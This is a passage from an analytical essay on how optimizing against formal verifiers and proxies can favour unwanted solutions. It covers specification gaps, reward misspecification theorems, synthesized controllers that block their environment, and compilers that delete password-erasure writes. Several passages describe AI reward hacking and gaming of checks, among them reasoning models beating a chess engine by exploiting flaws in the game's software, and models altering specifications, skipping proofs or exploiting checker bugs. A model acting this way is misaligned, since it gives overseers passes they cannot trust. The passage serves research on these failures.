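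#### Where the search starts

The odds that a program meeting the specification does what was intended may be poor from the start, even if they never change. An automated search that tries the shortest programs first has, in effect, a base distribution weighted mostly toward trivial code. Human programmers are at the other extreme. IronFleet's developers didn't exploit the gap in their specification because they were trying to build a working system. A language model trained on human code presumably starts closer to the programmers than to the search.

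How close depends on the task. If the model still exploits the specification in 1% of attempts, as in the table, but solves a harder task honestly only once in 10,000 attempts, then 99% of passes are exploits. The model exploits the specification no more often than it did on the easy task, but honest passes, which used to outnumber exploits, are now much rarer. I think this is the most important consequence of the conditioning result, because people are most likely to want heavy optimization on tasks where honest solutions are rare.

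### Russell's remark about unconstrained variables

*Of myths and moonshine* (2014), computer scientist Stuart Russell's reply on Edge.org to Jaron Lanier's *The Myth Of AI* (2014), contains the best-known statement of the argument's conclusion. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

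An objective that doesn't depend on a variable gives an optimizer no reason to prefer one value of that variable over another. The remark therefore holds only when the variable is linked to something the objective rewards and the optimizer has a reason to keep going, conditions that the word "often" leaves room for.

Suppose a vehicle has a weight allowance of 10 units to divide between its engine and its brakes. If the objective is to make the engine as large as possible, the best design has no brakes, because any weight used for brakes is unavailable for the engine. If the engine and brakes have separate allowances, the same objective doesn't affect the brakes. If they share the allowance but the engine only has to weigh at least 5 units, the brakes can weigh anything from 0 to 5 units, and optimization doesn't favor 0. Adding a penalty for each unit of weight makes 0 the best choice again.

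A pass/fail verifier resembles the vehicle with a minimum engine size. Russell's remark applies to it when there is also a cost or a second objective, and neglecting the omitted variable lowers that cost or improves that objective. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell later proved a version of the claim for misspecified rewards, under explicit conditions that include limited resources.

*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a similar doubt about the remark and then partly answers it. An AI that maximizes the production of widgets might gain from taking over the world, whereas one that needs to make exactly 15 widgets could apparently just make them. But suppose the reward is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets, and random events affect production. The expected reward then equals

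−variance(v) − (mean(v) − 15)².

Making 15 widgets on average satisfies the second term. The first term still rewards the AI for removing every source of variation, which could mean seizing control of its suppliers or of anyone who might interfere.

This reply is weaker once a proof is complete, because a program verified for all permitted inputs earns the full reward and leaves no uncertainty to reduce. The reply does apply while it is uncertain whether a program will verify. A verifier may run out of time on a complicated program, so a model can raise its average reward by writing programs that verify more reliably, which will often be simpler.

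Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* makes a broader claim than Russell's. The title is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for the idea that a powerful optimizer of a proxy will find the places where the proxy overstates the true value, even without any ill will. Similarly, when every bidder in an auction makes an unbiased guess at an item's worth, the winner has probably guessed too high. This reasoning depends on the auction selecting the highest bid, whereas a pass/fail verifier doesn't rank the programs that pass. *Goodhart's Curse* concedes that nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions for the curse, and gives a counterexample from Scott Garrabrant. If two quantities follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, choosing the option with the highest value of one is still the best way to get a high value of the other.

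Maier and colleagues argue that severe failure is plausibly the default under strong optimization. In such failures, pushing the proxy higher makes the true value fall, possibly without limit. But a pass/fail reward cannot exceed 1, and the argument requires something that can keep increasing after the program passes, such as speed or savings. How well it applies to a verifier therefore depends on what else people are optimizing.

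### Objections to the argument

Stopping at the first program that passes verification ends any further pressure to exploit what the specification omits. This is a good reason to prefer sampling until something verifies over prolonged training that rewards a model for efficiency. But the order of the search can already favor programs that exploit the omission. The search that tries the shortest programs first also stops at its first pass, and that program returns an empty list. Reinforcement learning doesn't stop in this sense, because each pass changes the model that makes the next attempt. Arbital lists "mild optimization", which limits how hard a system tries, as a possible remedy, but warns that an imperfect definition of mildness could also have loopholes.

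Intended solutions may also be the easiest to find. I see no general reason why they shouldn't be, and for everyday programming with a language model they probably are, because most of the code the model has seen was an attempt to do the job. Finding a gap also takes work when the specification is nearly right, such as one that places a requirement on every element of a list. If intended solutions are the easiest to find, training amplifies them because they are common, and exploits become rarer than conditioning alone would make them. The fourth premise is then false for that task. But this depends on the model and the task, and someone has to check it by examining outputs that passed, since the pass rate looks the same either way.

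The last objection is that a specification leaves no gap if it implies the intent. If people would accept every output it permits, the second premise is false, and no amount of optimization can produce an unwanted output that verifies, as long as the checker is sound and the assumptions hold. This is also true of a specification stricter than the intent. For sorting integers, it is enough to require sorted output with the same elements as the input, unless people also care about running time or secrecy. If they do, penalizing code length or rewarding speed can still favor programs that verify but that people would not accept.

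A partial fix to the specification helps less when optimization favors exploits. Suppose nine in ten of the exploits in the table return an empty list and the rest return a list of zeros. If nothing favors exploits over other passing programs, requiring the output to have the same length as the input cuts the exploits' share of passing programs from 10% to about 1%. But with a strong enough penalty on running time, the optimized program returns a list of zeros instead of an empty list, and still doesn't sort.

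## How this differs from optimizing a misspecified reward

Most research on Goodhart effects in AI concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent is trained on a numerical reward. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between that reward and what the agent's designers want. Sometimes people write the reward by hand and overlook something. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) mentions a racing game in which a boat spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track. For tasks that are hard to describe, such as writing a good answer, developers often train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and then train a language model to score well with it.

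A formal verifier differs from a reward model in four ways. It returns a pass or a fail, so the optimizer has no score to keep pushing up, as it does with a reward model. If the verifier is sound, it never passes a program that violates the specification, while a reward model makes errors. A proof covers every permitted input, but a reward model scores one response at a time, using a standard it learned from a sample. People can also read a specification, which they can't do with a standard that depends on millions of learned parameters.

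A hand-written reward falls in between. The boat's designers could read their scoring rule, and the game applied it without error. But the score was still a number to maximize, and it depended only on the races the boat actually ran.

### Maximizing compared with meeting a threshold

The difference between a numeric reward and a pass/fail check matters most when resources are limited. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world with L attributes, all of which people value. On a content recommendation site, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Increasing any attribute uses more of a limited supply of resources. A robot optimizes a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them.

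Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a robot has a budget of 10 to spend on two nonnegative attributes, a and b, so that a + b ≤ 10, and the true value is √a + √b. The best split is a = b = 5, which is worth 2√5, or about 4.47. A robot that maximizes a alone chooses a = 10 and b = 0, which is worth √10, or about 3.16.

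A specification would more likely require a to reach some level. The result then depends on the level and on what else the robot gains from:

| Objective | What the robot may choose | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Make a as large as possible | a = 10, b = 0 | 3.16 |
| a of at least 6 | Any split from 6 and 4 to 10 and 0 | 3.16 to 4.45 |
| a of at least 9.9 | Any split from 9.9 and 0.1 to 10 and 0 | 3.16 to 3.46 |
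| a of at least 6, then as much as possible for some other use | a = 6, b = 0, and 4 for the other use | 2.45 |

With the threshold at 6, the best permitted split is almost as good as the ideal one, and a split chosen at random from the permitted range is worth about 4.15 on average. Once a reaches 6, the robot gains nothing by taking more from b, so the theorem's proof no longer works. A threshold of 9.9 gives much less protection, because meeting it uses nearly the whole budget.

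The last row of the table shows the worst outcome. Here the robot can also spend the budget on something people don't value, and it earns more by doing so. The robot stops at a = 6 and spends the rest on that other use, leaving nothing for b, so people end up worse off than if it had simply maximized a. The password routine that leaks information through its running time has the same structure, with speed as the other use and secrecy as the omitted attribute.

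Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem is that optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually lowers the true value to any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough and a compactness condition holds. Compactness roughly means that a large enough change to the world in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable. In the example with a and b, the loss can't exceed 1.31 because b can't go below zero.

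In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth criticizes the theorem because it predicts harm only if the omitted attribute can fall low enough, and because its compactness condition excludes every utility function with a floor, although proxies can also fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth instead proposes the condition that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximizing the proxy then leaves the world worse than it started. Splitting the whole budget evenly between a and b meets this condition. Starting with a = 1 and b = 1, and the rest of the budget unspent, does not. That world is worth 2, and maximizing a alone raises it to 3.16, so even a crude proxy can help people who start with very little.

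### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse and colleagues ask when optimizing a proxy is guaranteed to be safe. They call a proxy *hackable* if one policy, or way of behaving, can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean any of three rooms and people value each equally. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though people value the two rooms more.

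The main theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" is that when agents may choose their actions at random, with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is always an unhackable proxy that fits neither case.

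Suppose a verifier gives each program a 1 for passing and a 0 for failing, and each program also has a true score of 1 if it is what people want and 0 if it isn't. Suppose also that every wanted program passes. Then no program can score higher than another on the verifier but have a lower true score, because the other would have to be a wanted program that fails. The verifier is therefore unhackable for single programs, however large the specification gap.

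A language model, however, produces many programs with different probabilities. The base model gives honest passes 9% of the time and exploits 1% of the time. Replacing it with a model that always gives an exploit raises the pass rate from 10% to 100% but lowers the share of wanted programs from 9% to zero, so the verifier is hackable. By the theorem, only a specification that admits exactly the wanted programs would prevent this.

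A hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, as Skalse and colleagues stress, and they describe their definition as arguably too strict. In the conditioning result, training the same base model against the same verifier raises honest passes to 90%. For verifiers, the definition is also too lenient in one respect, because replacing an honest pass with an exploit leaves the verifier's score unchanged and so doesn't count as hacking, even though people lose a program they wanted. Real verifiers also reject some wanted programs because they fail to find the proof, so two individual programs can be enough for hacking.

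### The four Goodhart mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart effects, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In their basic model, selection keeps every option whose measured value is at or above some threshold, so the model applies directly to a verifier that only passes or fails programs.

The *regressional* effect comes from noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, the options with the best scores tend to be lucky as well as good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give its size when both parts are normally distributed. Each additional point of proxy then brings, on average,

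Var(goal) / (Var(goal) + Var(noise))

points of the goal. If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. The goal still goes up, only more slowly than the proxy. Maier and colleagues note that avoiding larger losses requires extreme errors to be rarer than extreme values of the goal.

Soundness prevents wrong programs from passing by chance. A program that gives the right answer for half of all inputs has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten random tests, so among a million such programs, nearly a thousand will pass. If the specification defines the right answer, a sound verifier accepts none of them. If the specification is weak, exploits still pass, but the share of accepted programs that are exploits doesn't grow with the number of samples.

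*Extremal* effects occur when optimization leads to unusual cases in which the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model whose training data always favored longer answers. The reward model may learn to always score longer answers higher, and a language model optimized against it will then write answers that are far too long. A sound verifier avoids this problem because it is as reliable on unusual programs as on ordinary ones. But part of the extremal problem remains, because the belief that verified programs are good programs comes from experience with code that people wrote to do a job. IronFleet's specification worked well enough when its developers were writing the code, but it would be a poor target for an automated search.

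A *causal* effect arises when proxy and goal are correlated for a reason that optimization bypasses. A programmer who understands a task well tends to write both a good program and a proof that the verifier accepts, so passing the verifier is a sign of understanding. Training a model to pass may teach it to produce accepted proofs without teaching it what the program is for. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes the grades, which makes them useless as a measure of learning. The equivalent in verification is altering the specification or assuming the result without proof. Soundness does not prevent either, so someone has to run an *integrity audit*, a separate check for both.

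The *adversarial* effect requires an agent that exploits the measure to pursue its own goals. A model can sway a human rater or an AI judge with a confident tone, but not a proof checker. It can still deliberately search for gaps in the specification, or for bugs in the checker like the ones in Lean's kernel. Gao and colleagues thought that the models of 2022 were too weak for adversarial strategies, and warned that their results might no longer hold once models became capable of them.

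### Experiments with learned rewards

Those results are the best-known measurements of a Goodhart effect in language models. Human judgments are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with those of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection, which generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

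The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score typically rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original. The gold score closely followed

d (α − β d) for best-of-N selection, and
d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their decline was gentler. Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-N formula using up to 1,000 samples and then tested it successfully on up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

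A decline is not inevitable. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) optimized imperfect proxies in many small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

Gao and colleagues also point out that their curve reflects only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. The second mismatch is absent from their experiment because the gold model defines success. A sound verifier removes the equivalent of the first mismatch but leaves the specification gap, which is the equivalent of the second. Their curve is therefore a reason to prefer a sound verifier to a reward model, but it is not evidence of how much harm specification gaps do.

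*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) is a direct comparison with the same limitation. It used a tiny programming language with six operations, such as adding 1, doubling and squaring. Each of the 60 tasks had a hidden four-operation program, and a candidate program's score was the fraction of eight input-output examples it reproduced. One selector ran the candidates and kept the highest-scoring one. The other used a simple statistical model, trained on 1,000 scored programs per task, that predicted a program's score without running it. The model based its prediction on the program's length and on which operations and pairs of operations it contained.

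Both selectors averaged 0.08 with a single candidate. With 2,048 candidates, the selector that ran the programs reached 0.83. The learned selector's average peaked near 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, although its predicted scores kept rising.

Reddy and Karmakar call the selector that runs programs a "sound verifier", but it only runs a test suite of eight examples, which proves nothing about other inputs. More importantly, the experiment measures success by the same score that the selector maximizes, so the score could not have diverged from the goal. The result shows how badly a crude predictor can do under heavy selection, but not how a formal verifier performs with a weak specification. Testing that would require a goal that includes something the verifier doesn't check.

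Even the collapse of the learned selector depends on the setting. Reddy and Karmakar repeated the experiment with about 10 billion possible programs and up to 4,096 candidates. The simple predictor leveled off at around 0.19 and didn't fall significantly, while a stronger one was still improving at the 4,096-candidate limit.

They also trained a small language model on short Python tasks. When the reward came from a fixed predictor of test results, the predicted score rose from 0.44 to 0.62, while the score on the real tests peaked at 0.62 and then fell to 0.06. By the end, the model was writing degenerate answers about 17 tokens long. When the reward came from the real tests, the score on those tests peaked at 0.69 and ended at 0.46. That drop can't be a Goodhart effect, because the reward and the measure of success were identical, so some of the other run's decline may also be noise or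 unstable training. The difference between the final scores of 0.46 and 0.06 is still large, but it comes from one run of each kind.

### Objectives that people can read

With both verifiers and rewards, an optimizer can meet the objective exactly as written without doing what its designers intended, even when the measurement works correctly. The boat earned its points under the rules of the game, just as the empty list satisfies the weakest sorting specification. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which reasoning models such as o3 had to beat a chess engine. Once the models inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, they often won by exploiting flaws in the game's software.

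Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, identify compression as the common feature of such cases. Any evaluator reduces a rich set of human concerns to a simple signal, so it gives the same score to behaviors that people would judge very differently. They note that people often assume rewards from programmatic checks are robust against hacking, although these signals are narrow.

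Someone can find an omission in a specification by reading it, before any optimization takes place. If the specification for the ladder puzzle requires only that the answer not be negative, any reader can see that this is too weak. A reward model has no comparable text to read, and its developers usually learn about its blind spots from the outputs it rewards.

The value of this advantage depends on how well people read specifications, and the evidence is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, to judge whether rules for an agent in a simple game of capture the flag would keep it out of harm and let it complete its task. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Participants were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve what they read, so they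 did better on valid specifications and worse on invalid ones, a bias that makes gaps harder to find.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied misconceptions about a related language, linear temporal logic. It points out that a tool will apply a property even if the user who wrote it misunderstands it, whether the tool is checking a system or generating one. Preconditions and postconditions about lists and numbers are probably easier to read than formulas about time, so these results may not carry over to Dafny.

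The word "verified" could make matters worse by leading people to check less carefully. Someone who knows that a reward model's score is a rough estimate may keep checking the outputs, but a proof sounds final. This is a conjecture. Participants in the study by Siu and colleagues approved specifications too readily, but nobody told them that a program had passed verification, so the study didn't test the effect of the label. People also sometimes keep checking after the proofs are complete, as in the testing of lean-zip. To test the conjecture, an experiment could give reviewers the same program and specification, tell only half of them that the program is verified, and count the gaps each group finds.

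## Synthesized controllers and optimizing compilers

Whether optimization favors the specification gap depends on how the optimizer chooses among programs that pass verification. This is hard to find out for a language model, but easier for two older kinds of software: reactive synthesis tools, which construct a controller from a specification, and optimizing compilers, which rewrite a program to make it faster without changing its meaning. Neither needs machine learning, so people can read the algorithm that makes the choice. Both sometimes produce a result that provably meets its specification but that nobody wanted.

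### Satisfying a specification by breaking its assumptions

A controller runs indefinitely and reacts to an environment, such as its users or the rest of a larger system. Few controllers can do their job in every possible environment, so engineers write down assumptions about the environment as well as guarantees that the controller must deliver. The synthesis tool then builds a controller that satisfies

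assumptions → guarantees

whatever the environment does. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. A controller can therefore satisfy this one either by delivering the guarantees or by making an assumption false.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare a controller that satisfies its specification by breaking an assumption to a coach who promises a team's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can honor the contract by injuring a player in the last few minutes. They also write the specification as a payoff table that gives 0 if the assumptions hold and the guarantees fail, and 1 in the other three cases, so a controller that has broken an assumption gains nothing by delivering the guarantees.

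One of their examples is a controller that must grant every request at the next time step. The specification assumes that the environment makes infinitely many requests and never repeats one before receiving a grant. A controller that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the environment can only repeat it or stay silent forever, and either one violates an assumption.

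Generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), is a popular class of specifications with a stricter reading of the implication. The controller must keep guarantees of the form "this never happens" at least until the environment breaks an assumption of the same form. The controller that grants nothing now fails, because it ignores the first request before the environment has broken any assumption. But Bloem and colleagues point out that the same controller passes again if the guarantee requires only that each request *eventually* receive a grant, since there is no moment at which the controller has violated that guarantee.

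### A robot that parks in the way

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, demonstrate the problem with a robot and a moving obstacle that share a small maze:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Robot's goal | Passage | Obstacle's goal |
| Bottom | Obstacle's goal and starting cell | Passage | Robot's goal and starting cell |

Walls separate the top and bottom cells in the left and right columns, so the only way between the rows is through the middle column. In each round, the obstacle moves first, and the robot moves after seeing where it went. Each can move one cell or stay put, and neither can enter an occupied cell.

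The robot must visit both of its goals infinitely often. It can't do this if the obstacle stays in the passage forever, so the specification assumes that the obstacle, which is another robot, also visits both of its own goals infinitely often.

A sensible robot would wait until the obstacle has moved to the top row, enter the bottom middle cell, and stay there until the obstacle reaches the top right. It would then go up and left to its own goal. The two would take turns in the same way on the return trip and on every trip after that.

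The slugs synthesis tool produces a different controller. If the obstacle doesn't set off at once, the robot moves into the passage and stays there, trapping the obstacle. If the obstacle does set off, the robot waits until the obstacle is in the top row, then drives to the bottom left cell, which is one of the obstacle's goals, and parks there permanently. Either way, the obstacle can no longer keep visiting both its goals, so the assumption is false and the specification holds even though the robot never reaches its own goal at the top left.

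Majumdar and colleagues tried five mazes, with up to 20 rows or 63 columns, and in every one the usual algorithm produced a controller that made the robot block the obstacle. They then let the obstacle move two cells at a time and jump over the robot, which made blocking impossible. The same algorithm now produced controllers that performed the intended task, which is good evidence that the gap in the specification had caused the blocking. In the smallest maze, the controller grew from 10 internal states to 35.

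The mazes don't show how often this happens in practice, because Majumdar and colleagues designed them to make blocking possible. The researchers also ran the usual algorithm and their repaired one on three examples that come with slugs. These examples contain no assumptions that something must keep happening, and both algorithms returned the same controllers. However, the researchers report that synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that break assumptions.

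### Why the solver finds blocking first

The usual algorithm works in rounds, collecting the states from which the controller can satisfy the specification and ranking each state by the round in which it was added. The controller then moves to states of lower rank, or stays at the same rank if it can't go lower.

A state qualifies in the first round if the controller can reach its goal from there without the environment reaching its own goal first, or if the controller can keep the environment from ever reaching that goal. Majumdar and colleagues give an example in which a state on the way to the controller's goal has the same rank as one from which the controller can only block the environment, so the ranks provide no reason to choose one over the other.

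The algorithm's formula implies that the ranks can also favor blocking the environment outright. Suppose a controller can either trap the environment away from its goal or let the environment reach it, after which the controller can reach its own goal. The trap qualifies in the first round. The other move leads through the environment's goal, which qualifies only in the second round, after the algorithm has established that the controller can succeed from there. A controller that avoids higher ranks must therefore set the trap.

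The argument's fourth premise, that whatever breaks the tie favors unwanted behavior, is therefore true of this solver on these mazes. The solver returns blocking strategies because it finds them early, not because anyone rewarded blocking or because blocking serves a goal of its own.

A preference for simple controllers would also have favored blocking, because blocking controllers are small. In the original 3-by-2 maze, the blocking controller from slugs has 10 states, while the repaired algorithm's controller, which lets the obstacle through, has 46.

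### Requiring that the environment can still succeed

Adding the assumptions to the guarantees doesn't repair the specification, because "if A, then A and G" is logically equivalent to "if A, then G". Requiring both A and G unconditionally is too strict, because the robot can't make the obstacle move.

Majumdar and colleagues instead require the controller to be *non-conflicting*. Let R be the set of infinite runs that can occur with a given controller, and A the set of runs in which the assumptions about what the environment keeps doing hold. Let pfx stand for the set of all finite beginnings of the runs in a set. The requirement is

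pfx(R) = pfx(R ∩ A).

In words, whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have some way to continue that meets its assumptions. The slugs robot violates this condition as soon as it parks permanently, because no continuation lets the obstacle visit both goals again.

This is not a property of single runs. Suppose the obstacle never moves and the robot waits in its starting cell forever. A well-behaved robot could produce this run, but so could one that would trap the obstacle as soon as it set off, so the run alone doesn't show whether the robot is well behaved.

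The proof uses two small graphs of possible runs. In the first, the environment can reach its goal from every state, but it can also loop forever without reaching it. The second graph contains only the looping run. Any requirement on single runs that holds for every run in the first graph therefore also holds for the second. But the first graph is non-conflicting and the second is not, so no requirement on single runs is equivalent to non-conflictingness.

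Engineers could still forbid the robot to park in particular cells, but they can't state the general requirement as another GR(1) condition, or in any other language whose formulas are checked against one run at a time. Majumdar and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm so that a state qualifies only if some path leads from it to the controller's goal. This excludes states where the controller can only block. The worst-case running time grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as before, but the new algorithm took about ten times as long on the original mazes.

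Earlier proposals restricted which assumptions were allowed. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, wanted an assumption to constrain only the environment, meaning that the environment could satisfy it whatever the system did. Bloem and colleagues discuss a condition of this kind and call it rather strong. In the maze, for example, the assumption doesn't meet the condition because the robot can block the obstacle, yet a good controller exists.

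Majumdar and colleagues describe a gap in the repair, too. While the sensible robot waits in the bottom middle cell, the obstacle can reach the top right but can't go back to the bottom left. If the obstacle has to recharge its battery at the bottom left before it continues, the robot has trapped it. The controller is still non-conflicting in the model because the model doesn't include the battery.

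### A compiler that deletes a safeguard

A compiler's specification requires the compiled program to behave like the source program. The language definition determines what counts as behavior, which typically includes a program's outputs but not its running time or what it leaves in memory.

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D’Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) describes a function that reads a password and returns only its hash. Before returning, the function overwrites the password with zeros so that an attacker who later reads the program's memory won't find it.

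A standard optimization called *dead store elimination* removes instructions that write values the program never reads. The program never reads the zeros, so the compiler deletes the instructions that write them. The function returns the same hash slightly sooner, but the password stays in memory.

D'Silva and colleagues call this the *correctness-security gap*: a formally sound and correctly implemented optimization preserves what the code computes but breaks a security guarantee the programmer built into it. They attribute the gap to the model used in correctness proofs, which tracks the state of the program, including its variables and the functions it is currently running, but not the state of the machine. A function's local variables cease to exist in the model when the function returns, but on a real computer their bytes stay where they are until something overwrites them.

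The model also omits running time. In another of their examples, a programmer makes both branches of a decision do three multiplications and three additions, so that an observer timing the program can't tell which branch ran. In one branch the three calculations are identical, so the compiler does the calculation once and multiplies the result by three. The answer is the same, but that branch now finishes sooner, so the observer can tell which branch ran.

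Programmers and compiler developers disagree about whose fault this is. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that compiler developers expect programmers to follow the language specification strictly and understand its assumptions, while programmers may wrongly assume that their code is secure. The dispute resembles the one over IronFleet's missing exactly-once guarantee.

### A pass with a machine-checked proof

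D'Silva and colleagues write that researchers have proved dead store elimination correct, by which they mean the transformation in general. Ordinary compilers such as GCC use it without a proof of their own code. If GCC deletes a safeguard, that shows a gap in the definition of correctness, but it isn't an example of a proof failing to prevent the deletion.

The verified C compiler CompCert provides a direct test because its optimizations have machine-checked proofs. CompCert's *Elimination of unneeded computations over RTL* contains the proof for the pass that removes useless work. The pass determines which registers and memory locations the rest of the program needs. If an instruction only writes to a location that the program no longer needs, the pass replaces it with one that does nothing.

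The proof relates the original program's memory to the optimized program's through a relation called magree, which allows the two memories "to differ arbitrarily on some locations", namely those the program no longer needs. When a function returns, these locations include its entire area of the stack, which holds its local data. The proof ends with a theorem that the optimized program reproduces the original's behavior step by step.

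This pass removes writes such as setting a local key to zero just before returning. The theorem covers the removal, since the leftover key is one of the differences that magree permits. The pass keeps ordinary function calls. It also keeps writes that the programmer has marked as *volatile*, a keyword that means the compiler must treat every access as significant. A safeguard written in either way would survive this pass.

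During register allocation, the compiler decides where a program keeps its values, and it copies some to the stack if the processor runs out of registers. Besson, Dang and Jensen (2019) show in *Information-Flow Preservation in Compiler Transformations* that this can leave a secret key in a stack location that the source program never mentions, so the programmer could not have erased it. They built a checker that finds such leftovers and adds instructions to overwrite them, then tried it on CompCert. The compiler's existing correctness check accepted the patched programs, but the extra instructions made them slower.

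### Measurements on ordinary compilers

Daniel, Bardin and Rezk (2022), in *Binsec/Rel*, tested how well the erasure of secrets survives compilation. Their tool follows pairs of executions of the compiled code whose inputs may differ only in the secrets. If the relevant memory can differ when the function returns, some trace of the secret remains. They compiled 17 functions for erasing secrets with ten compilers (versions of GCC and Clang) at several optimization levels, which produced 1,156 programs.

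Dead store elimination was the main optimization that undid the erasure, but turning it off was not always enough. Some common workarounds also failed. Programmers can easily misuse volatile pointers to data, for example by making the pointer volatile but not the data it points to. At higher optimization levels, calling the erasing function through a volatile pointer could make GCC copy additional values, possibly including secrets, to the stack. Four methods worked in every setup: the dedicated functions explicit_bzero and memset_s, memory barriers, and a linking technique called weak symbols.

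These results concern compilers without correctness proofs, so they are weak evidence of how often CompCert would leave secrets behind. But they show that the problem affects real compilers and that programmers have reliable ways to avoid it.

### When speed breaks the tie

A compiler's definition of correctness allows it to keep the zeros or delete them, and it deletes them because writing zeros takes time. The fourth premise holds here because compiler developers deliberately reward speed, and a safeguard with no effect on the output only slows the program down. In the maze, it held because the solver happened to find blocking first. The compiler case is like the vehicle that ends up without brakes because its designers penalize every unit of weight.

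Even so, most of the writes that dead store elimination deletes are probably useless. The pass treats all unneeded writes alike, and it does harm only when a write has a purpose that the language's semantics don't capture. Programmers who write security code add such writes deliberately, so the harm falls mainly on them.

Optimizing for speed can also help security. Daniel and colleagues checked 4,148 compiled programs for *constant-time* behavior, meaning that neither the path a program takes nor the memory addresses it uses depend on secrets. Clang's optimizations sometimes broke this property, but GCC's tended to preserve it. One likely reason is that GCC replaces some branches with straight-line code, which can be faster and doesn't reveal the outcome of the condition. However, GCC introduced violations even with optimizations turned off. The effect of optimizing for speed on an omitted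 property therefore depends on the property and the compiler, and has to be measured.

As in the maze, the repairs add the omitted property to the tool's requirements. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (Vu, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a way for programmers to mark values that must exist at particular points in a program, such as the zeros that overwrite a password in memory. The compiler must then preserve those values as it preserves outputs, though the programmer still has to know which values to mark. Vu and colleagues added this to LLVM, the framework behind Clang, with almost no changes to individual optimizations.

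Checking for leaks automatically is much harder than checking correctness. Deng and Namjoshi (2016), in *Securing a Compiler Transformation*, prove that one can check in polynomial time whether a removal of dead stores was correct. Deciding whether the removal introduced a new leak is PSPACE-hard for programs with finitely many states, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist, and for programs in general it is impossible. They therefore give a cautious version of the optimization that runs in polynomial time and prove it secure, though it may keep some dead stores that it could safely have removed. They also show that for several other optimizations, correctness implies security, so the usual correctness proof is enough.

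## Language models trained against verifiers and proof checkers

People can't learn a trained language model's tendencies by reading it, as they can with a compiler or a synthesis tool, so they have to infer them from its output. In the experiments below, researchers fixed the specification or theorem in advance, and a model wrote the program or proof. Most also based the training reward on the verifier's response.

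A model can get a pass without doing what people wanted by exploiting a weak specification, the surroundings of the proof, or the checker. For a sorting task, this might look as follows:

| What the model exploits | What it might do | What is wrong with the result |
|---|---|---|
| A weak specification | Return an empty list when the specification requires only sorted output | The proof is sound, but the specification permits an unwanted program |
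| The surroundings of the proof | Delete a requirement, or tell the verifier to accept it without proof | The proof is incomplete, or it proves something other than the original specification |
| The checker | Use a bug in the verifier to get a false claim accepted | The proof is false |

Of the three cases, only exploiting a weak specification involves a sound proof and an inadequate specification. In the other two, the specification may be perfectly good, and the fault lies in how people established that the program met it. "Reward hacking" against a verifier can mean any of the three, and evidence of one is weak evidence of how common the others are.

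### A model that learned to return zero

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on programming puzzles translated into Dafny. Each task had a description in ordinary language, a specification, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. Tan used 618 tasks for training and another 265 for validation. A program scored 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also scored 0 if the model had changed a precondition or postcondition, or had told Dafny to skip part of the proof.

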